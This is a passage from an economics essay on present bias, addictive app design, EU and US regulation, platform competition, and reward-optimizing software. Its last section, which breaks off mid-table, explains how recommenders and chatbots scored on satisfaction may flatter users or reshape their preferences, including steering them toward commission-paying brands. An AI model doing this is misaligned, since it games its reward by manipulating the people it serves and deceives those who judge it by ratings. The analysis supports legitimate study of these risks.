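The person in the middle row cares little about the future but sticks to the plan. A rational addict can be like that, and can ruin his health without ever wanting to change his plan. Only the person in the last row would pay today to have somebody take the phone away tomorrow.

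In 2001 the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. They found that American smokers cut down after their state passed a cigarette tax increase but before it took effect, much as a rational addict would. Present-biased smokers also look ahead, so this evidence fits both theories. But the theories differ in their implications for welfare. A present-biased smoker gives too little weight to the harm she does to her future self, so a tax that makes her smoke less can leave her better off by her own standards. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that the best cigarette tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher than if smokers were rational addicts.

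When a woman plans an early night but stays up on her phone, it isn't obvious why her plan should count for more than her later choice. One reason to favour the plan is that she will probably agree with it again in the morning. But plans can be wrong too, as when someone who means to leave a party at ten stays until two because they underestimated how much they would enjoy it. A plan deserves more trust when the person has lived through the same kind of evening many times, and when they will give something up to make themselves stick to it.

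With persuasive advertising, an observer often has to choose between a buyer's old tastes and her new ones. Here the woman's tastes needn't have changed, and what she does can be judged against her own plan. A demand curve leaves out that plan, because it records what people choose when they buy. It would count the late night as a gain worth 1.6, although she would have paid to avoid it.

### From slot machines to feeds

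Slot machines are the older example of a product that critics say works this way. For her book *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did years of fieldwork in Las Vegas and interviewed gamblers and machine designers. Heavy players told her they played to stay in what they called the machine zone, a kind of trance in which they forgot about time, money and other people. They weren't really playing to win, and a jackpot could even annoy them because it interrupted the game.

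Much of what Schüll describes is well documented. Manufacturers replaced coins and levers with credits and buttons, so players no longer had to pause between bets, and the industry openly measured success by how long a customer stayed at a machine. On a modern machine a chip determines the result, and designers can program the display so that a losing spin stops just short of the jackpot more often than it would on mechanical reels. A player who bets a dollar across many lines and gets 30 cents back has lost 70 cents, but the machine still responds with lights and music. In laboratory studies, players' bodies reacted to such losses much as they did to real wins.

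It is much harder to show that these features cause addiction. Experiments on whether near misses make people play for longer have had mixed results. Schüll talked mainly to people with serious gambling problems and had no comparison group who had spent the same years playing duller machines. Her interviews are good evidence of what designers were trying to do and what compulsive play feels like, but we can't tell from them how many of those gamblers would have had trouble with an older machine or with cards.

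Economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in their policy brief *Digital addiction* that social media, like gambling apps, is available at all times and that companies keep refining it through A/B tests. The design features usually blamed for making these products hard to stop using fit the economic definition of addiction fairly well, though they relate to different parts of it.

Unpredictable rewards strengthen the urge to continue. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked fast and persistently at a key that released food after an unpredictable number of pecks, and kept pecking long after the food stopped. Videos in a feed are somewhat similar. If exactly every tenth video were wonderful, a viewer could watch it and put the phone down, knowing that the next nine would be dull. If each video has a one in ten chance of being wonderful, the next is always as promising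 as the last, so no point is better than another for stopping.

Endless feeds and autoplay remove the pause at the end of a page or an episode, so a viewer now has to act to stop rather than to continue. The pause matters for a present-biased person because it puts a short delay between the decision and the pleasure, and the woman in the worked example refuses whenever the benefit is even slightly in the future. Each decision is also small, so a viewer may accept one more short video forty times in an evening, even though she would have refused all forty if they had been offered together.

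Notifications tempt people to open an app more often, and each extra visit strengthens the habit before it can fade. Streaks, which reward people for using an app every day, have the same effect on habit. Many notifications are useful, though, and most people would want to know at once that their child's school has called.

Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is addictive if users would prefer not to have it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. If it makes people want to allow themselves more time on the app in future, it is just engaging. Increased use alone therefore doesn't show that a feature is addictive. They call for more research on the distinction, which is needed because evidence that people overuse an app doesn't show which feature is responsible, or whether any single feature is.

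### An experiment on 2,000 phones

There is much better evidence on how far people overuse these apps. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults for *Digital Addiction* (2021) through ads on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Before the experiment, more than half said they used their phones too much. About 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while about 42 percent didn't want to change it.

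To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than people who had never had the offer, and in the three weeks after that they spent 12 minutes less. If no habit were involved, their use should have gone straight back up when the payments stopped.

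The researchers also told people about the payments three weeks before they began, which allowed a test of Becker and Murphy's theory. A rational addict who knows that scrolling will soon cost him $2.50 an hour should cut down at once, because a weaker habit will make it easier to earn the money. The participants understood the habit well enough to predict quite accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended. Yet they hardly cut down in advance, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on that knowledge. Their response was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits, and may have been zero.

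To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached. Participants received no money for using the limits, but 89 percent used them, 78 percent kept limits that constrained their use through the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

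People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. This is hard to explain if they were rational addicts. The tool could only stop them from doing something they might later want to do, and a person who expects to follow through on their plans has no reason to pay for that.

Participants knew about the problem but underestimated it somewhat. In every survey, those without payments or limits went on to use the apps more than they had predicted, by an average of about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them how much they had been using the apps.

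Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, caused 31 percent of the participants' use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the effect of the limits, and a rough calculation shows why. After the payments ended, their effect shrank from 19 minutes to 12 in three weeks. If it went on shrinking at that rate, the after-effects would add up to

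19 + 12 + 7.6 + 4.8 + … ≈ 52,

which is nearly as large as the original cut of 56. A reduction that lasts for good therefore ends up almost twice as large as it was at the start, since each period also benefits from the reductions before it. Applied to 22 minutes, this gives

22 × (1 + 52/56) ≈ 42

minutes a day. The full model is more careful about what people foresee, and gives 48.

Unlike the 56-minute and 22-minute figures, the 48-minute figure depends on the model. The researchers assumed, for example, that demand is linear. They also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely; if the limits removed only part of them, the true figure is higher. They report that most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger effect.

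### A small average loss

The same experiment also gives reasons not to treat social media like cigarettes. People who received the payments scored modestly higher on an index of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. For people with limits the gain was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change, although a few weeks of lighter use may be too short to affect them.

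The brief also includes an estimate by Allcott and colleagues that overuse caused by self-control problems costs the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about 22 cents a day. For 254 million American users, that is roughly $20 billion a year. The loss per person is small because people enjoy the extra minutes. In the worked example, the woman loses 12 from the late night but gains 10, for a net loss of 2.

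By comparison, the economists cite estimates that a single platform gives American users from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. Even if the true cost of overuse were twice their estimate, most people could still be better off with social media than without it. Most participants said their smartphones made their lives better, while 19 percent said the phones made their lives worse.

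The surplus figures may overstate the platforms' value, though. One person may want a lot of money to leave a platform because all her friends are on it, and still wish that none of them were. Leonardo Bursztyn, who also studied the East German television viewers, worked with others on this problem. They found that social media appears to benefit users when each user's choice is considered alone, but that the total is negative after counting the harm to people who stay off it. This is the emulation Galbraith described, and it would be a problem even if everyone had perfect self-control.

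The effect also varies widely from person to person. According to the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A rule that protects the most affected people may therefore be a nuisance to others.

The experiment also dates from 2020, when short videos were much less common than they are now and the pandemic had pushed up screen time, although the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic changed. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, so we can't learn much about children from the results. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had less effect.

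### More use and less approval

The time people spend on an app can rise while the time they think they should spend on it falls, even if they like the app.

Suppose users of a video app spend 60 minutes a day on it, but would choose 50 if asked the day before. The company tests two changes. Better search helps people find videos they love, so use rises to 70 minutes and people would now choose 60. Autoplay also raises use to 70 minutes, but people would still choose only 50. The two changes look equally good in an A/B test that compares minutes, though autoplay has doubled the time users would rather have spent on something else, from 10 minutes to 20. If the company then adds streaks and more notifications, use might reach 80 minutes while users would choose only 40, and every change would have counted as a success in testing.

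The experiment shows that such a gap existed in 2020 and was large for some people. It measured the gap only once, so it can't show whether users' approval has fallen as apps have changed.

Asking users whether they are satisfied will help only if the company asks at the right time. A woman up late watching a video on her phone might well give it a thumbs-up, because at that moment she feels the benefit and gives too little weight to the harm. She might answer differently at breakfast. To learn whether people approve of their own use, a company could ask them in advance how long they want to spend, or offer them a limit and see whether they keep it.

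Arrington took repeat purchases without regret as a sign that consumers' desires were their own. Many people in the experiment came back every day and regretted it. By the test Arrington borrowed from Frankfurt, their desire to scroll is at least partly one they would rather not have. A company with only engagement data would see the return visits but not the regret. It is a separate question whether a rival could win these users with an app that is easier to stop using.

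### K.G.M. v. Meta

American courts have started to consider whether companies are responsible for this kind of overuse. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first social media addiction case to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health.

ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube negligent, and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snapchat's owner settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

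Her lawyers focused on design because a 1996 American law, Section 230, shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. They built the case on features the companies had made themselves, such as endless feeds and autoplay. During the five-week trial, the defendants repeatedly objected that the case was straying into content. Design and content are hard to separate, since an endless feed of dull material would not keep many teenagers scrolling.

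In early June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico had also found that Meta's platforms harmed children, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that as well.

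The verdict could matter a great deal if it stands, because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. It is much weaker as evidence about social media in general. The jurors had to decide whether two companies had been careless and whether that carelessness had contributed substantially to one woman's illness. They did not have to estimate how many other users the same features had harmed, or how much.

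### Europe's off switch

European regulators can act on design without waiting for an injured user to sue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had done neither properly. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender system, and describes how a constant supply of new videos can put users into "autopilot mode".

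The European Commission also objected that TikTok's tools for limiting screen time were too easy to dismiss. That fits the experiment, in which most people could not lift their limits at once. The Commission's proposed changes include disabling endless scrolling over time and adding effective breaks, including at night. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. TikTok could be fined up to 6 percent of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

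*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes two later sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. The first, in July, concerned the protection of minors. The second, in early November, concerned "rabbit holes", in which the recommender keeps showing people similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image after they have watched some.

On 11 November the Commission also proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, and its rules would apply 12 months after it came into force, according to *The Digital Fairness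 Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

The draft treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which people mostly associate with buying things. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see this as a clarification of how existing law is now understood. The clarification is sensible for businesses that earn money from attention, since their users may never buy anything.

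The main draft rule on addictive design would require companies to let users switch it off. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the rule covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. The draft's examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI.

The Commission considered requiring companies to switch such features off by default but decided against it. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises this decision in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). One reason the Commission gave was that the stricter rule could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58 percent of consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that users have to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears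 a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people came to resent the privacy rules instead of the companies.

The American experiment gives some support to this criticism. Allcott and colleagues note that few people use the limit-setting tools that most large platforms and phones already have, partly because the tools are buried in menus. When researchers guided people through the tools, nearly nine in ten set limits. About two in five participants didn't want to change their phone use at all, which is the case for leaving the features on. But switching autoplay back on would take these people only a few seconds, whereas somebody who loses 100 minutes a day may never find the switch.

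How easily users can reverse their choice also matters. If a man turns autoplay off at breakfast but can turn it back on at midnight with one tap, he still makes the decision at midnight. Some of the limits in the experiment made people wait two, five or twenty minutes before they could have more time. A similar short wait before autoplay came back on would leave him free to change his mind, but he would have to do so before the next video was in front of him.

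## Whether competition protects consumers from want creation

Competition is the usual answer to worries about want creation, and it was Hayek's. The argument applies to products as well as to advertising. If a café pushes syrupy drinks, its regulars can go to another that still makes good coffee. Similarly, if many people would rather spend less time on an app, a rival should be able to win them over with one that is easier to put down.

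Competition protects the regulars only if they can compare the two cafés while they can still taste the difference. They also have to be able to leave, which is harder if all their friends meet at the old place. And they have to foresee what six months of syrup will do to them, because afterward they will be content where they are. Even customers who meet all these conditions can lose from competition, as a model of free apps shows.

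### Two platforms and four hours

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, consider free platforms that earn money from their users' time. Each platform first chooses how addictive to be. Addictiveness, in their sense, lowers the value of joining but makes each further minute more tempting. A user's long-run self then decides which platforms to join, knowing how her short-run self will later divide her time among them. She can protect herself by not joining a platform, but she can't join and then use it cautiously.

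Habit formation is one way to get this pattern. Early use sets a level that she becomes accustomed to, and on a more addictive platform she later needs more time to get the same enjoyment. In one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples, the enjoyment from a hours on a platform with addictiveness d is

1 − e^−(a − d).

With d = 0, two hours are worth 0.86, and no amount of time is worth more than 1. With d = 1, she needs an hour to get back to zero, and two hours are worth only 0.63. But after any number of hours, another minute adds about 2.7 times as much as it would on the harmless platform.

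Suppose she has four free hours in the evening, two platforms to choose from, and nothing else she would rather do. If neither platform is addictive, she spends two hours on each and gets

2 × (1 − e^−2) ≈ 1.73.

Now one platform raises its addictiveness to 1. She divides her time so that the last minute is worth the same on both, which means spending exactly one hour more on the addictive platform. The split is therefore 2.5 hours to 1.5. The addictive platform has gained half an hour of her time to sell to advertisers, and her enjoyment has fallen to 1.55. When the other platform does the same, the split returns to two hours each, and she gets

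2 × (1 − e^−1) ≈ 1.26.

Neither platform has gained anything, but neither will go back alone, because it would lose half an hour to the other. The user could leave one of them, but four hours on a single addictive platform would be worth only 0.95 to her, so she stays on both. The platforms can therefore keep raising addictiveness until she is about to drop one of them:

2 × (1 − e^−(2 − d)) = 1 − e^−(4 − d).

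This happens when d is about 1.38, and her enjoyment is then 0.93.

She would have done better with only one platform. It would get all four hours anyway, so it would have no reason to become addictive, and she would get 1 − e^−4 ≈ 0.98. (Ichihashi and Kim assume that a platform with nothing to gain from addictiveness leaves it at zero, which is reasonable if adding it costs even a little.) The second platform would have added another 0.75 if both had stayed harmless, but the addictiveness they add to compete for her time reduces her total by slightly more than that.

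### When a second platform helps

The result depends on her spending the whole evening on her phone in any case. Suppose instead that she has only one hour, and that she loses sleep or conversation worth 0.5 for each hour on the phone. A single harmless platform would keep her for about 42 minutes and leave her 0.15 better off. This platform does gain by becoming addictive, because if it raises d to 0.31, she stays for the full hour and is no better off than if she had never joined.

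With two platforms, neither can go that far, because she would drop the one that did and keep the other. Addictiveness settles at about 0.16, and she comes out 0.07 ahead. Competition helps her here because a platform without a rival would take time from the rest of her life. But in the four-hour example, the platforms could only take time from each other.

Real users are probably somewhere in between. The people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut their use when someone paid them to, so their total use isn't fixed. A teenager who already scrolls from the end of school until bedtime is closer to the four-hour case.

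Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that must spend money to become more addictive. If this is expensive enough, competition increases addictiveness regardless of how much time users have, and the platforms would earn more if they all agreed to a cap. For example, they might all let users hide "likes" or stop infinite scrolling.

In the model, a legal limit on total screen time can stop platforms from taking time from sleep, but they will still compete for the remaining hours. In the four-hour example, a limit of two hours on each platform would end this competition, since neither could take time from the other. Users can't achieve this by setting limits on their own phones, because one person's limits don't affect how a platform designs its product for everyone.

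All this assumes that a platform can hold users longer only by giving them something worse. But better search can make a video app both more worth joining and harder to leave. When platforms compete with features like that, Ichihashi and Kim find that competition improves quality regardless of how scarce users' time is. The case for competition therefore depends partly on whether platforms can gain an extra half hour of use more easily with useful features or addictive ones.

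### Paying with money instead of time

A platform that charges a flat fee and carries no advertising earns nothing from an extra hour of use. Netflix is one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples. In their model, such a platform sets addictiveness to zero because people will pay more for a better product, but users aren't necessarily better off paying.

In the four-hour example, having two harmless platforms is worth 1.73 to the user, and having only one is worth 0.98. Each platform can therefore charge her 0.75, the value it adds when she already has the other. The table compares the possible markets, with prices in the same units as enjoyment.

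| Market | Addictiveness | Enjoyment | Total price | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free platform | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Two free platforms | 1.38 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| One platform that charges | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two platforms that charge | 0 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 0.23 |

The two paid platforms, which are harmless, give her nearly twice as much enjoyment as the two free, addictive ones, but she keeps only a quarter as much after paying. Her ability to drop one platform and spend all her time on the other protects her from either pair. Going from two hours to four on a harmless platform adds only 0.12, because she has already had most of what it offers, while the same two hours add 0.46 on a platform with an addictiveness of 1.38. Threatening to leave therefore gets her more from the addictive pair.

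Ichihashi and Kim prove that users do better with competing free platforms than with paid ones whenever the total time they spend is fixed and they lose nothing by spending it. The comparison favors free platforms in one respect, because it counts no harm from advertisements, which Becker and Murphy thought viewers mostly dislike. It favors paid platforms in another, because a streaming service whose subscribers cancel when they stop watching has some reason to keep them watching, even if it sells no advertising.

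### Leaving alone and leaving together

This model has only one user, so it leaves out any worry about what her friends are doing. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on that worry with more than 1,000 American college students. It defines a trap as a market in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody used it.

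Each student who used TikTok or Instagram first said how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The researchers told her that a computer would draw an offer at random, and that if they selected her, she would receive it only if it was more than the amount she had named. Naming too high a price could therefore only lose her an offer she would have liked. She then answered the same question assuming that all participating students at her university would get an offer too. Finally, she chose between keeping all the participating students' accounts open and deactivating all of them, including her own, with money attached to one of the options.

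The average answers below are from the researchers' later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves and everyone else stays | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The user leaves and the others also get offers to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaves, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

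The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be if nobody on her campus had the platform. If she alone quit, she would be another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. An economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok was doing her a lot of good.

Non-users wanted the platforms gone even more. Of those who didn't use TikTok, 83 percent would have paid to have others leave it. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76 percent gave for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok.

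The researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps to check that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies or reacting to how the questions were framed. Students valued having those apps around, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them.

The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, and the average of $6 is small. The TikTok answers are not entirely consistent, though. Sixty percent of its users put a negative value on it in the experiment, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Perhaps some users would like a four-week break with all their classmates but would not want TikTok abolished.

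The students were also volunteers, and only about half of the users the researchers approached agreed to take part. The researchers promised to carry out a mass deactivation only if they could recruit more than two thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at about 45 percent on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubts that the deactivation would happen probably didn't cause the negative figures.

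A rival can do little for people in such a trap, because a student who would be happier on a calmer app still won't find her friends there. Bursztyn and colleagues say it isn't obvious that splitting the market among more platforms would help. Some of them have founded Nomo, a company that works with retailers and other businesses to organize group breaks from social media. This is a market solution of a kind, but they admit that nobody knows whether many people will take it up.

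Traps also let companies create demand in an unusual way, by making life worse for people who don't use the product. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. Apple's iPhones show messages from other phones in green bubbles, which some American teenagers dread. The teenager's shoe advertisement worked in the same way. Such traps may extend beyond social media. Among people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex, 44 percent told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would prefer a world without any of those brands, though no money depended on their answers.

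### Why no rival warns the customers

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson explained why a company often can't profit by telling a rival's customers about costs they don't foresee.

In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about parking or room service when they book, but end up spending $20 on such extras, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price down to $80. An honest competitor called Transparent charges $100, includes all the extras, and warns everyone about Hilton. The warned guests realize that they can avoid Hilton's extras with a little effort, for example by taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If they value that effort at $10, a stay at Hilton costs them $90 in total, compared with $100 at Transparent. They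 therefore stay at Hilton, and Transparent gains no customers from the warning it paid for.

An app that warned people about a competitor's autoplay could gain few users by doing so, because many of the people it convinced would switch autoplay off and keep using the competitor's app.

Customers do learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer avoidable bank fees the longer they have been with their bank. But new customers keep arriving, and companies keep inventing new fees.

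In the hotel example, competition at least returns the hidden profit to guests through cheaper rooms, though careful guests gain at the expense of careless ones. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study markets where the visible price can't fall far enough to return that profit. They find that competition exposes hidden charges on good products more reliably than on bad ones.

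Suppose that a product is worth $10 to buyers, the visible price can't go below $3, and every seller adds a hidden charge of $15. If the product costs $6 to supply, sellers charging the $3 minimum make $12 on each customer. If four sellers split the market equally, each averages $3 per customer in the market. A seller that reveals the hidden charges can offer an honest price of $10, win every customer and make $4 on each, so one of them will do it. But if the product costs $12 to supply, a seller that charges an honest $10 loses money. Every seller therefore keeps the charge hidden and makes $6 on each customer, even if there are a hundred sellers.

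A better alternative can make this worse. Suppose a new product leaves informed buyers $6 better off than before. They will now pay at most $4 for the old product, which costs $6 to supply even in the cheaper case, so its sellers no longer gain by being honest about it. Informed buyers switch to the new product, while the rest see the old one's visible price of $3 and think it is a bargain. Heidhues and colleagues think this explains how expensive, actively managed investment funds survive alongside cheap index funds.

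The buyers in these models are wrong about prices, and their tastes don't change. But a habit, like a later charge, burdens customers after they sign up. Free apps also have something like a minimum price, because an app that paid people to join would attract many who took the money and never opened it. If most users don't foresee the habit, competitors of a habit-forming app may have little to gain by pointing it out.

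### Commitment, subscriptions and reputation

Markets offer some help, because some people will pay for limits on their own phone use and companies could sell those limits. Kőszegi (2005), in *On the Feasibility of Market Solutions to Self-Control Problems*, notes that the right prices could bring people's consumption to the level they would approve of, by charging them for the future harm at the moment of use. He first considers companies that charge a joining fee plus a price for each use, and whose customers, once they join, buy from no one else.

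That last condition is hard for apps to meet. A woman who wants to go to bed on time might gladly sign up in the morning for a video service that charges her a dollar for every ten minutes she watches after eleven at night. At eleven, though, she could avoid the charge by opening a free one. Competition lets her choose a good contract in advance, but it also gives her a way out of it later.

Employers may be better placed to provide this kind of help, for example through compulsory pension saving. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), David Laibson observes that private institutions use many such constraints to help people with self-control problems, but don't advertise them. So the market does provide help with self-control, mostly as part of something people want for other reasons, such as a job. This suggests that companies don't expect to win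 many customers by promising to restrain them.

Subscriptions give a seller less reason to hold people's attention, and they let a dissatisfied customer punish the seller by cancelling. But people often forget to cancel. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card records to show that cancellations were much higher in months when subscribers' cards were replaced and they had to actively renew. They estimate that inattention and the trouble of cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue on average from a given group of initial subscribers. Such a seller's ideal customer may be one who has forgotten about the service, and her monthly payment is poor evidence that she still wants it.

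Reputation restrains sellers most when customers dislike what a seller did and know whom to blame. Many players objected when video-game companies introduced loot boxes, which give players randomly chosen virtual items. Ichihashi and Kim take the backlash as a sign that users don't necessarily see such features as an improvement. A seller that gradually changes its customers' tastes is less likely to face a backlash, because the customers like the result.

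The best evidence that markets protect consumers from want creation is how often heavily promoted products fail. Ford launched the Edsel in 1957 with one of the most expensive campaigns the car industry had seen, and discontinued it about two years later. Quibi, a service that made short shows for phones, raised $1.75 billion and closed in December 2020, less than eight months after its launch. Both failures support Rothbard's argument that companies can't simply manufacture wants.

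But people rejected the Edsel and Quibi before getting used to them, while they could still easily compare them with other cars and other ways to pass the time. A rival would find it harder to undo a change of taste that had already happened. Suppose every café in town has served syrupy drinks for two years, and a newcomer wants to sell good espresso. It would first have to persuade people to drink coffee they now find harsh until they liked it again. If it succeeded, the other cafés could buy good beans too and share the customers without having paid to win them back.

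## Why an optimizer rewarded for satisfaction may change what people want

A café chain can change its customers' tastes just by keeping the menus that score best, and software can do the same with far more options and customers. Recommender systems and chatbots often learn from the reactions of the people they influence. Such a system, if trained to get high ratings, may get them by giving people better things or by changing what people like, and developers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

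### Four premises and a news reader

The argument that such a system may change what people want has four premises:

1. The optimizer can influence what people want.
2. Some wants are cheaper to satisfy than others, so people who have them give higher scores for the same effort.
3. The score covers a long enough period for the higher ratings to make up for the cost of changing people's wants.
4. At each moment, the score reflects the wants people have by then, including any that the optimizer has changed.

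If all four are true, changing people's wants scores higher than serving the wants they started with. An optimizer that tries enough alternatives will tend to find such a change and keep it, even if nobody intended it.

Suppose a news app asks a reader to rate each session out of 10. She likes in-depth reporting and gives it a 6. The app could move her to short clips instead. It mixes in more and more clips over three sessions, which she rates 4 each, and by then she likes clips so much that she rates every later session 9. Over n sessions, the reporting earns 6n points, while the move to clips earns

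3 × 4 + 9(n − 3) = 9n − 15.

The two are equal at five sessions, with 30 points each. Over ten sessions, the move to clips earns 75 points and the reporting 60. But she would originally have given a session of clips only a 2, so by her first tastes those ten sessions are worth

3 × 4 + 7 × 2 = 26.

The app's score is a quarter higher than it would have been, but by her original standard, she gets less than half as much.

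The table changes the example in one respect at a time.

| Change to the example | When moving her to clips starts to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 6th session |
| Her tastes take ten sessions to change | 17th session |
| Her tastes can't change | Never |
| Once she likes clips, she rates them 7 | 10th session |
| Once she likes clips, she rates them 6 | Never |
| The score covers only five sessions | Never |
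| The score uses her first tastes | Never |
| For the same money, better reporting would earn an 8 | 16th session |

The last row is Rothbard's argument about the blue cleanser, which is that changing her tastes has to do better than improving the product, not just better than leaving it as it is.

Many systems have no fixed last session and simply count later rewards for less. If each session counts δ times as much as the one before it, the change costs 2(1 + δ + δ²) points and later brings in 3(δ³ + δ⁴ + …). It pays when

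5δ³ > 2,

which means when δ is above about 0.74. An optimizer that gives the next session three quarters of the weight of this one would already gain by moving her to clips.

### What each reward signal favours

A seller paid for purchases gains when customers keep wanting more. A trading card manufacturer earns nothing more from a child who is happy with a full set, so it releases another set. A company paid for attention gains when people use its product out of habit. If someone stays up late on her phone and regrets it in the morning, the company loses nothing as long as she comes back.

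An optimizer scored on satisfaction benefits when people's wants are modest and easy to meet. Suppose a household wants ten things and owns seven. Galbraith expected producers to sell it more things while persuading it to want twelve. A system scored on the household's contentment would do better if the household came to want only the seven things it already has, which would not require anyone to make or sell anything.

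Flattery is another easy way to raise satisfaction, because agreeing with someone takes no skill. A chatbot that tells a man his business plan is brilliant may get a better rating than one that points out a flaw in it. The tendency to tell users what they like to hear, at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is called sycophancy. It can raise ratings within a single conversation, before the man's wants have changed. Over time, he may also come to expect praise and find honest criticism rude, much as the café's regulars came to find espresso harsh.

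Galbraith's dependence effect, in which the process that satisfies wants also creates them, can arise with software as well as with factories. But he expected people to become restless and always want more, and his argument doesn't support expecting the same result from a system scored on satisfaction, which would lose points for making people restless.

In that respect, satisfaction is a better reward signal than purchases or engagement. But its failures may be harder to notice, because the people affected don't face rising bills or feel regret.

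Most companies that score their systems on satisfaction also have to make money, and this commercial pressure is a concern in several recent works. A 2026 paper on models that adapt to each user, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the term "preference laundering" to describe a system gradually moving users' wants in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them. A shopping assistant could do this by giving a man a taste for brands that pay it a commission and then helping him find them.

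### Experiments on simulated users

Researchers have mostly tested the argument on simulated users, computer programs whose tastes change by rules the researchers chose. These experiments can show whether a training method will find and use an opportunity to change tastes, but not how easily real people's tastes change.

The study closest to the news reader's case is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022). They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer its direction was to their taste. At each step, the recommender offered a selection and the user picked something. The user's taste then moved towards nearby tastes that the recommender seemed likely to serve well. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, and a recommender could get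 more reward from them.

Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender, trained to maximize its reward from the next choice alone, with one trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. They also tried adding a penalty for changing users' tastes too much. To decide what was too much, they defined "safe shifts", changes that a designer trusts not to be especially harmful. Candidates included no change at all and the change that would occur under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

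The table shows the average total value of what users picked, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Users' first tastes | Tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
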